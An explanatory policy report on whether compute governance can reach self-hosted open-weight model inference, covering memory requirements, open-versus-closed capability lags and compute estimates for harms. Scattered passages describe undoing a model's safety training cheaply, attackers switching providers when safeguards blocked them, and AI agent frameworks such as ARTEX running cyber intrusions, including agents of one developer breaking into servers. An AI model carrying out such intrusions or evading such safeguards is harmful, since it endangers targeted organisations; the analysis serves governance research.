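# Whether compute governance can reach inference on self-hosted models

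## What is compute governance, and what changes when users run models themselves?

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware to influence who builds and uses artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies do this by controlling, monitoring or allocating the chips that AI systems depend on. "Compute" is short for computing power, and covers the chips, the software that operates them and the data centres that house them. Compute governance is already in use. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the European Union attaches legal duties to models whose training took a very large amount of computation, and several governments pay for their own computing centres.

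These measures target large things such as chip factories, data centres, companies and long training runs. A finished AI model, however, is a file. If its developer publishes it, anyone with a suitable computer can run the model without asking the developer for anything.

### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of arithmetic steps. The model's weights are the numbers that determine what those steps do. During training, the developer passes huge quantities of text or images through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is running the trained network with its weights fixed. A language model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines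 an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download, whether or not the developer also shares the training data and code.

Both jobs are usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two open-weight language models, training the larger one, with 116.8 billion weights, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. A single H100 would have needed about 240 years. Running the model takes one chip with 80 GB of memory.

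The gap is wider still when counted in FLOP. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) assume for a cost estimate that an H100 peaks at 990 trillion operations a second and achieves 30% of that in practice. On those assumptions, the training run took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. For inference, a common rule of thumb is two operations per token for every weight used. The larger gpt-oss model uses 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 10^13 FLOP, and training took as much computation as some 200 billion such replies. The developer trains the model once, and anyone who copies the file can use it without repeating that computation.

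### Why governments chose compute

AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Data and algorithms, like trained models, are easy to copy, so a government has few ways to recall them once they are published. A chip is physical, and while one person uses its capacity, nobody else can. Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on four properties that follow from this: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They had mainly large AI projects in mind, and each property applies differently when one person is querying one copy of a model.

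The clearest difference is that self-hosted models are harder to detect than large training clusters. A training cluster can hold tens of thousands of chips and draw dozens of megawatts, in a building that covers several football fields and needs permits and a power connection. A single copy of a trained model needs so little hardware that Sastry and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find the computers that run it. Even when a data centre is visible, outsiders can learn little about the models inside unless its owner monitors the machines and reports on them.

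Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. This lets a provider cut off a customer who rents the chip, but it doesn't work when the user owns the chip, because no outsider can disconnect it.

Hardware is also easy to measure. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking, so a rule can set a numerical threshold. The compute used in a small inference job can be measured too (10^13 FLOP in the example above), but it indicates almost nothing about danger, since generating a soup recipe takes as much compute as generating malicious code of the same length. Sastry and colleagues concede in a note that the link between compute and impact is looser for deployment than for training, because some single inferences, and some users, carry far more risk than others.

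When they wrote, one company (TSMC in Taiwan) manufactured the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips, and it relied on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands made. This bottleneck applies to high-end chips in general, including many used in consumer devices. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of all kinds. Controls on chip production that were broad enough to cover inference at home would therefore mostly affect ordinary electronics.

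The four properties therefore belong to large concentrations of hardware, where inference often happens. Most AI compute goes to inference, and a service with many thousands of simultaneous users needs thousands of chips in specialised data centres, which a regulator can find. But if a million people each run their own copy of a published model, the total compute is large and nobody owns it centrally.

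Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance could not reliably "reach" the hardware needed to run a few copies of a model that needs little compute, and that other policies would have to deal with those cases. The first guardrail they propose is to exclude consumer-scale hardware from compute governance, because monitoring it would intrude on nearly everything people do with computers.

Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question instead of training it for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case in which training compute stays at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, while the compute spent on use grows a hundredfold. Someone who downloads the weights of such a model avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run it, which at the scale of the leading services would cost much more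 than the training did. Open-weight models would then be less useful and also less dangerous. This argument is sound, but it applies most strongly to heavy use. A person who needs one good answer can leave a slow machine running overnight, provided the model fits in its memory. Compression also makes self-hosting easier. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that it packs capabilities that once needed a cloud into models small enough for consumer hardware.

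### One request by two routes

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a popular library of downloadable models. Hugging Face used AI to investigate the break-in. According to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on closed models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus blocked the reverse engineering as a suspected attack, so the company turned to open-weight models.

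An engineer who wants to know what a piece of attack code does can ask a hosted endpoint, a service that runs a model on its own machines and sends back the answers. She first opens an account, gives payment details and accepts a usage policy. Her question is sent with a key that ties it to her account. The operator's software checks the key and counts the request against a rate limit, the cap on how much one customer may ask in a given time. Filters may screen the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches her, and the operator can log both. If the logs later suggest abuse, the operator's staff can investigate, tighten the filters for all customers or close the account. For example, CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then used what it had learned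 to strengthen its safeguards.

On the other, shorter route, the engineer downloads the weights once, loads them with freely available software and types her question. Her own processor computes the answer, and she doesn't need a network connection. The model may still refuse, because developers train refusals into the weights, but she can change those weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model from Meta for under $200 of computing.

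Toh and Jain write that a developer who hosts a model can monitor usage, limit request rates, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things for a downloaded copy.

When users run a model themselves, the account check disappears because they don't need an account. A download site may require one, but anyone who has the file can pass it on. Developers can still publish a usage policy, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. Meta's licence terms for its open-weight models prohibited military applications, but military users allegedly adopted the models anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites this case as evidence that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. A developer has to notice a breach before it can enforce its terms, and it rarely will if it can't see how the model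 is being used.

When users run a model themselves, they decide whether to log its use, and any logs stay on their own disks. The speed of their hardware, rather than a host's rate limit, determines how fast they can run it. A host can fix a flaw for every customer at once, whereas an improved version of an open-weight model helps only where people choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer also can't suspend a user's access. OpenAI acknowledges that after release, determined attackers could train a model's refusals away and that it would be unable "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

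Tse and colleagues trace these losses to the developer giving up control of the interface between user and model when it publishes the model. Customer checks, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployments all depend on that control. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so the point does not come only from such companies' rivals. The losses and the benefits also come together. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists five distinctive properties of downloadable models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to adapt and run them locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw them or to monitor their use. These properties let the engineer at Hugging Face get her answer, and they would also have prevented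 anyone from stopping an attacker who wanted one.

An organisation that runs its own model can rebuild much of the safeguarding a host would provide. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes guidance in which Microsoft and Nvidia warn that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" and that companies may have to supply their own. A hospital, for example, can log its staff's questions and filter the model's answers, so its employees still face real controls. But someone running a model alone at home is both operator and user, and can remove any control as easily as install it.

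Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use. But the ratings are based on evidence from four commercial vendors, and Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in their coverage.

### Who stands between user and model

People run open-weight models in four settings, which differ in who else is involved.

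| Setting | Who owns the hardware | Who stands between user and model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal machine | The user | Nobody |
| Pool of volunteers' machines | Many separate people | The other volunteers, and whoever runs the coordinating software, if anyone does |
| Rented server | A cloud provider | No model provider; the cloud provider controls the machine underneath |
| Third party's hosted endpoint | The host | The host, but not the model's developer |

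In a volunteer pool, participants lend each other computing capacity, typically by each holding part of the model and passing intermediate results along. The user depends on strangers, but no single company has to be in charge.

Entrepreneur's *Should You Run Your Own AI or Pay a Provider?* distinguishes self-hosting from using a hosted endpoint by who runs the model. A customer who rents a virtual machine with a graphics processor and manages it alone is therefore self-hosting, even though people call both arrangements "the cloud". The cloud provider knows whom it bills, which chips they use and for how many hours, and it can switch the machine off. Unlike the operator of an endpoint, it does not handle individual questions and answers.

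Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, offer hosted endpoints for open-weight models, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. These hosts have every control that the engineer met on the first route, but the developer who published the weights has none of them. A customer whom one host turns away can try another or download the same weights. Self-hosted inference therefore covers personal machines, volunteer pools and rented servers, where no model provider handles the request.

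Governments, developers and chipmakers have several levers that might bear on these settings:

- Training-compute thresholds place legal duties on a developer when the training of a model passes a set number of FLOP.
- Release decisions determine whether a developer publishes a model's weights, when, and to whom.
- Export controls restrict the transfer of advanced chips, and in some proposals of weights, to other countries.
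- Know-your-customer (KYC) rules oblige a cloud provider to establish who its customers are and who owns or controls them.
- Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into a chip or its firmware that report on, limit or set conditions for what the chip does.
- Laws against misuse, and defences at the places where harm would occur, apply once somebody is already running the model.

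## How much hardware does a capable open model need?

Memory mostly determines whether a model can run on a personal machine or needs a server. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic in inference, works quickly only on numbers held in its own memory. If some of the weights don't fit there, the computer has to fetch them from somewhere slower for each token, which can make the model very slow.

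### The memory rule

In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates the memory a model needs with a simple sum:

memory = (number of weights × bytes per weight) + cache + overhead

Developers have commonly stored each weight, also called a parameter, in 16 bits (two bytes), so a model with 30 billion weights takes 60 GB. Quantization rounds the weights to fit in fewer bits, which lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the same weights would take 15 GB, but the file takes about 16 GB because it also contains the scaling factors that turn the rounded numbers back into usable ones. Epoch uses an average of 0.54 bytes per weight for 4-bit models.

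The cache stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so the model doesn't have to recompute them. It grows as the conversation gets longer. Epoch allows about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens, and another 2 GB for software overhead.

The sum counts all the weights, including those the model doesn't use for a given token. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides most of the weights into groups (the experts) and uses only a few groups for each token. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, since the next token may need different experts.

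### Three models and the machines that hold them

| Model | Weights | Size of the weights at about 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba, 2025) | 31 billion | 17 GB | One gaming card with 32 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | 117 billion | 63 GB | One data-centre chip with 80 GB, or a laptop with 128 GB |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | Sixteen H200 data-centre chips with 141 GB each |

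With the cache and overhead, the Alibaba model needs about 26 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. That fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500 when Epoch made its estimate. Epoch estimates that this card can hold a model of up to about 40 billion weights, and its predecessor, the 24 GB RTX 4090, one of up to about 27 billion. But reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens per output. On Epoch's assumptions, the cache then grows to about 16 GB, and the total of 35 GB no longer fits on the RTX 5090. The user can compress the cache, or keep part of the model in the computer's main memory, which slows the answers.

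OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80 GB chip, which agrees with the rule and leaves 17 GB for the cache and overhead. The model is about twice the size of the RTX 5090's memory, but it doesn't need a data-centre chip, because on some laptops the main processor and the GPU share one pool of memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) notes that Apple's most expensive MacBook Pro has offered 128 GB of this shared memory since at least May 2024.

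Kimi K3 is too large for the memory of a typical AI server with eight H200s. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published its weights on 27 July 2026. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the developers of vLLM, a program for running large models, K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. At half a byte per weight, the weights would take up 1.4 TB, but Hyperstack, a cloud company, downloaded the files and measured 1.56 TB. Eight H200s have 1.13 TB of memory in total, and sixteen have 2.26 TB. K3 is harder to compress further than most models because Moonshot trained and released it in a 4-bit format. Thunder Compute, another cloud company, estimates that a 16-bit version would need 5.6 TB.

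One user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page described running K3 on two servers with eight H200s each. The first attempt, with vLLM, failed because the program loaded about 130 GB of weights onto each chip, apparently due to a bug, and left too little room for the cache. vLLM's installation instructions, *Kimi K3* (2026), nevertheless list this hardware as verified. A rival program, SGLang, loaded 103 GB per chip and worked, producing 16.8 tokens a second for a single request, which is faster than most people read.

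Hyperstack says the minimum is one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have more memory each. Thunder Compute reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but that is for commercial services with many customers. The user's report shows that a private copy needs far fewer.

Very few individuals own sixteen H200s, but they can rent them. Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour on "spot" capacity, which is spare machines that a provider rents out cheaply but can take back at short notice. That is about $1,500 a day, which a small company or a determined individual with a short project could afford.

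When the user with sixteen H200s sent 54 requests at once, the machines produced 147 tokens a second in total, almost nine times as many as for one request. A host with many customers can therefore sell each answer for much less than a lone user would pay to produce it on the same hardware. This gives most people a financial reason to use a hosted endpoint for K3 instead of a private copy, though the reason is weaker for a model that runs on a card they already own.

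A home user could also try to run K3 from a disk. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, according to Hyperstack, or about 52 GB at 4 bits. If a home computer read all of them from a fast solid-state drive, at 7 GB a second, each token would take over seven seconds and an output of 20,000 tokens would take about 41 hours. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would speed this up somewhat. So a home user could get an occasional answer from K3, but couldn't use it for work that takes many steps, such as running an AI agent.

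### How far open models trail closed ones

The hardware matters for governance only if the models that fit on it can do something worth controlling. The most capable models are closed, meaning only their developers and chosen partners hold the weights. Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a time lag.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Epoch AI measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. The average delay was four months, or six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to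 October 2025, was three months.

Epoch warns that its figure may be too low, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, and the index covers only models with enough public results.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares open and closed models on cyberattack skills alone and estimates that open models lag by four to seven months. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated company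 networks. One of these requires 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

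The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model, GLM-5.2, and concluded that it probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". This is compatible with AISI's result, since a few months can make a large difference when closed models are improving quickly.

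It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. On Epoch's general measure, it widened slightly, from three months to four. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's work on the subject, includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, trails by six to seven months on cyber skills. The methods differ too much for these numbers to show a trend, but in each case the delay is a matter of months. AISI describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare before others can use the same skills without safeguards.

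### When frontier performance reaches a single graphics card

These delays apply to the best open models of any size, many of which are too large for any home computer. Epoch's August 2025 study estimated that the best models that run on a single consumer card trail the best models in the world by 6 to 12 months. In its data, for example, the Alibaba model described above scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model of December 2024, had scored 52.

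Epoch used the memory rule to work out the largest model that would fit on the best gaming card of the time. It then fitted one straight line to the scores over time of the strongest open models below that size, fitted another to those of frontier models, and measured the average time gap between the lines. The open models lagged by 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

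The agreement between the first three figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two tests. The longer delay on LM Arena is consistent with Epoch's caution that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate also assumes short conversations of 8,000 tokens, which overstates what the card can do in longer ones. However, Epoch counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, and a user who accepts slower or lower-quality answers can run a larger model.

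The estimate's most serious weakness is its age. The newest closed model in the comparison is GPT-5, and as of late November 2026 Epoch's list had no newer estimate for consumer cards. Closed models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, particularly at long autonomous tasks, which need long outputs that strain a small memory. The 6-to-12-month estimate may still hold, but it does not measure the present gap.

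### Bigger models and cheaper capabilities

The largest open models are becoming too big to run on home computers. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, has 400 billion weights. K3, released fifteen months later, has seven times as many. Memory on Nvidia's top gaming card grew by only a third in the latest generation, from 24 GB to 32 GB.

The hardware needed for a given level of capability keeps shrinking. GPT-4, which ran in a data centre in 2023, had 1.8 trillion weights according to Epoch's data, though OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. A year later Google's Gemma 2, which has 27 billion weights and can run on a gaming card, scored slightly higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on both GPQA-Diamond and LM Arena. Two tests don't show that the models are equal in everything, and a small model has less room for obscure facts.

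The price of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen, by a factor of five to ten each year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). The paper compiled current and past prices for running models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The decline is due partly to cheaper hardware and better algorithms and partly to economic forces, so the hardware requirement has probably fallen more slowly than the price.

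*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* comes closer to isolating the effect of better models, because it holds the machine's memory constant at 128 GB. The best open model that fitted scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but the index gives no basis for treating a score of 20 as twice as intelligent as a score of 10. The improvement is still large, though the 2026 model fits only because many of its weights were compressed to about 2 bits, and the compressed copy may perform worse than the original.

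*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that better chips and algorithms have two effects. More people can afford a given capability (the access effect), and whoever has the most compute can reach capabilities that nobody had before (the performance effect). The paper is about training, but the argument also applies to inference.

The implications for compute governance depend on the harm. If a task becomes dangerous at a fixed level of skill, controls on large hardware only delay the day when a home computer can do the task. If an attacker needs a better model than the defender has, the attacker must keep up with the frontier, and the best open models will probably still need servers that somebody sells or rents out. Two separate questions are how much computation particular harmful tasks use and whether people can pool several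 home machines to hold a model too large for any one of them.

### Why nobody can count self-hosted use

Nobody knows how many people run models on their own hardware. The best public figures come from services such as OpenRouter, an American company that passes customers' requests to many different models, and these figures exclude self-hosted requests. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), citing an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, reports that 60% of the tokens in OpenRouter's American traffic in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

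The committees' report, published in November 2026, warns that such data could "drastically understate" how widely Americans use Chinese models, because companies can run them on private infrastructure. The warning is right about total use, but the true share of open models could still be below 60%, because many customers of closed models buy directly from the developer and don't appear in OpenRouter's records either.

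Hosts' own figures also leave out what happens on private machines. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Fireworks alone processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, which shows how large the hosted market has become.

Indirect measures don't solve the problem. A download counter counts a company that serves thousands of employees the same way as a student who deletes the file after an hour, and it misses every copy people pass on. Sales of graphics cards include cards bought for games and video editing. Electricity use doesn't reveal what a card is doing either, since a card running a model can draw as much power as one running a game.

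The remaining option is to ask people. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a seven-month investigation in which committees gathered written submissions and documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the company behind the Cursor programming tool) and held briefings with them. The committees learned, for example, that Anysphere had built its own model on one of Moonshot's, but still concluded that the extent of use across the economy was difficult to track. A committee wouldn't know which individuals with gaming cards to ask, and those individuals have no such paperwork to hand over.

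## Which harms use enough compute to be noticed?

Nobody can count self-hosted models, but a regulator might try to spot the people who use them most heavily. This would reveal a harmful use only if it needs an unusual amount of hardware and an outsider can tell it from lawful work on the same hardware. Making abusive images on a gaming card meets neither condition. A site with ten thousand data-centre chips is easy to find, but lawful companies run sites that large too, so finding one doesn't show what the chips are used for.

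### From tokens to chips

The rule of thumb of two operations per token for every active weight (a weight the model uses for that token) converts a number of tokens into an amount of hardware:

time on one chip = (2 × active weights × tokens) ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved)

An open model with 40 billion active weights falls between gpt-oss-120b, which has 5.1 billion, and Kimi K3, which has 104 billion. It uses 8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or 8 × 10^18 FLOP for 100 million tokens. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 10% of that peak, one H100 would process the 100 million tokens in about 22 hours. A trillion tokens need ten thousand times as much compute, and processing them in one day would take roughly 9,300 H100s running at the same rate.

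The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | H100 time for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|
| None (40 billion active weights, 10% of peak) | 22 hours |
| 30% of peak | 7 hours |
| 1% of peak | 9 days |
| 5.1 billion active weights, as in gpt-oss-120b | 3 hours |
| 104 billion active weights, as in Kimi K3 | 58 hours, spread over several chips because one can't hold the model |

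For a lone user who mostly generates text, 10% is too high. The chip must read the active weights from memory for each new token and spends most of its time waiting for them. The user who ran K3 on sixteen H200s got 147 tokens a second from 54 simultaneous requests, about 0.2% of the chips' peak performance. At that speed, generating 100 million tokens would take all sixteen chips eight days.

But most of the tokens in an AI agent's work are input. At every step the agent rereads its instructions, its notes and the results so far, and a chip processes input much more efficiently than it generates output. If the software keeps its cache from the previous step, it doesn't have to recompute the repeated part. A token count can therefore overstate the computation by a factor of ten or more. The rule also leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which becomes significant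 in long conversations. Such estimates are good enough to distinguish a task that needs one chip from one that needs a thousand, but too rough to rule out that it needs three.

### What six harms would take

The next table applies the same baseline to six kinds of harm. The amount of work for an intrusion comes from a test described below, and the other amounts are round numbers chosen for illustration.

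| Harm | Work assumed | H100s needed | A lawful job of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a weapon | 1 million tokens of conversation | One for 13 minutes | A student's questions over a term |
| Abusive images | 1,000 images | One for 8 hours | Artwork for a game |
| Fraud | A million messages of 500 tokens | One for just under 5 days | A personalised advertising campaign |
| One cyber intrusion | 100 million tokens | One for 22 hours | An authorised security test |
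| Mass persuasion | A 500-token message to each of a million people every day | Five, continuously | A retailer's customer-service chatbot |
| A population of agents | A trillion tokens a day | 9,300, continuously | A commercial host |

Unlike language models, image generators refine a whole picture in repeated passes, so the estimate assumes a model with 12 billion weights that makes 30 passes over 4,000 small patches. That takes about 3 × 10^15 FLOP, or half a minute on the H100 and somewhat longer on a gaming card. Someone has to see the picture to tell whether it is abusive.

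A fraudster needs more computation than that, but still only one chip. Fraud is much easier to notice once the fraudster sends the messages, because they pass through email or telephone companies and the money passes through banks.

Advice on weapons needs the least computation of all. Even if the user let the model reason a thousand times longer, the conversation would take only nine days on one chip. The laboratory work is more likely to limit this harm. Hong and colleagues tested that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomized trial with 153 novices. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a complex virology procedure, one group with language models and the other with the internet alone.

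In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the whole procedure, compared with 6.6% in the group without them. That is about four people compared with five, so the difference means very little. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped at all.

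The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It can't rule out a modest benefit, and it doesn't show what trained biologists could do with such help or what later models can do for anyone. Even if the benefit turns out to be large, compute use will give no warning of it, because the conversations would be as short as before.

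### What real intrusions have used

The best data are on cyber intrusions, because both testers and investigators have counted the tokens used. In March 2026 AISI published results for seven models on two simulated networks, including the 32-step company network on which it later tested open models. It gave the models budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

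A month later AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over the whole company network in three of ten attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens each. Mythos is a closed model, and its number of active weights is not public. If an open model reaches the same skill with 40 billion active weights, a person with one rented H100 could make such an attempt in about a day.

Attackers in the real world have used more. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October 2026 that an espionage group with links to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used AI agents to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The group used ARTEX, a free program for testing the security of computer systems. ARTEX breaks an objective into smaller tasks and hands them to specialised agents (Shivam, *ARTEX explained*, 2026). The attacks took 11 days, according to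 Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), and CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine of the organisations. Most of the 200 targets may therefore have kept the attackers out.

ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens of input in a single intrusion, iTnews reports in *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. That is fourteen times AISI's larger token budget. Under the baseline assumptions, one H100 would take 13 days to process that input, or little more than a day if nine-tenths of it was repeated text that the software had cached. Without caching, nine intrusions of that size in 11 days would have kept about eleven H100s busy, a number that a small company could own.

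Check Point, an Israeli security company, found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases open to the internet. One operator spent about two weeks attacking ten services that distribute unofficial iPhone apps. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) reports Check Point's figures, which show that this campaign used about 36 billion tokens and cost $700 to $1,500. On the baseline assumptions, processing that many tokens would take two dozen H100s the full two weeks. But the operator paid only two to four cents per million tokens, which suggests that most of the tokens were repeated input and required much less computation.

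The amount of compute in these campaigns was also a poor guide to the harm, and a regulator who ranked the operators by compute could easily have put one who earned nothing near the top. The 36 billion tokens yielded more than 300 stolen certificates for signing apps, of which three were usable. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes another operator, who set agents to steal cryptocurrency. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages in pursuit of 292 objectives and earned nothing, partly because they sometimes mistook a successful server reply for a successful theft. By contrast, some intruders using ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours, according to an FBI notice described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

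### Did the attackers host the model themselves?

Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. The public evidence doesn't establish that the group downloaded a copy. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", which is consistent with a paid service but doesn't rule out a private copy. In Business Standard, the journalists Ding and Anderson note that open-weight systems attract hackers because hackers can run them locally, and then mention CrowdStrike's finding, but they don't claim that Vapor Panda ran its model that way.

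The design of ARTEX doesn't settle the matter either, because it has no model of its own and can connect to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, including hosted endpoints and vLLM on a private server.

Still, evidence from other ARTEX campaigns suggests that attackers use hosted endpoints. The FBI describes a tool that connects to outside model providers, and it says DeepSeek's smaller "Flash" models are popular partly because they are cheap and have no visible safeguards. Three of Check Point's ten installations had American models configured. Researchers saw safeguards interrupt the work only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. An attacker who can get around a refusal by changing provider has little reason to buy hardware.

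The clearest report of self-hosting concerns a different campaign, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky described in November 2026. Help Net Security reported that the language model ran on the attackers' own command server. Taken literally, this means they hosted the model themselves. But they used CyberStrikeAI, which, like ARTEX, is a framework for directing a model, and Help Net Security may have meant only that the framework ran on their server. The victims would have received the same commands in either case.

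These campaigns are strong evidence that open-weight models help attackers, but only weak evidence about self-hosted inference, because in several of them a company was probably processing every request and could have refused.

### Persuasion and large populations of agents

A propagandist who sends one short message a day to each of a million people needs about five H100s. Sending them to a hundred million people would take nearly 500, and long conversations with each person would take thousands. The hardware needed for persuasion can therefore range from what fits in a small office to a data centre. However, a campaigner can do much of it with far less compute by writing a few hundred versions of a message and sending each to many people. A smaller model would also need less compute, about an eighth as much in the case of gpt-oss-120b.

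Of the six cases, only very large populations of agents always need conspicuous hardware. A trillion tokens a day would support ten thousand agents that each use AISI's larger budget every day. Even with a tenfold saving from caching, the operator would need more than 900 H100s. An installation of that size would need a lease and a power contract, and the supplier would remember the order.

A swarm of attackers using a trillion tokens a day would still look like a business, since that is less than 2.5% of what Fireworks alone processes. An inspector who found 9,300 chips would have good reason to ask the owner what they were used for, but couldn't tell from the chips alone whether they were running the attackers or a translation service. At this scale, a regulator can use compute to decide where to investigate, but would need the operator's records or monitoring of the machines to find out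 what they are doing.

### Ord's case that open weights will matter less

If models come to need much more inference for their best work, more harms might require enough hardware to be noticed. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, raised this possibility in the essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) works out the consequences in more detail, using a scenario in which the compute spent on each task rises a hundredfold while training compute stays at about the level of GPT-5. Free weights would then matter less to a large user, who would still have to pay for all that inference.

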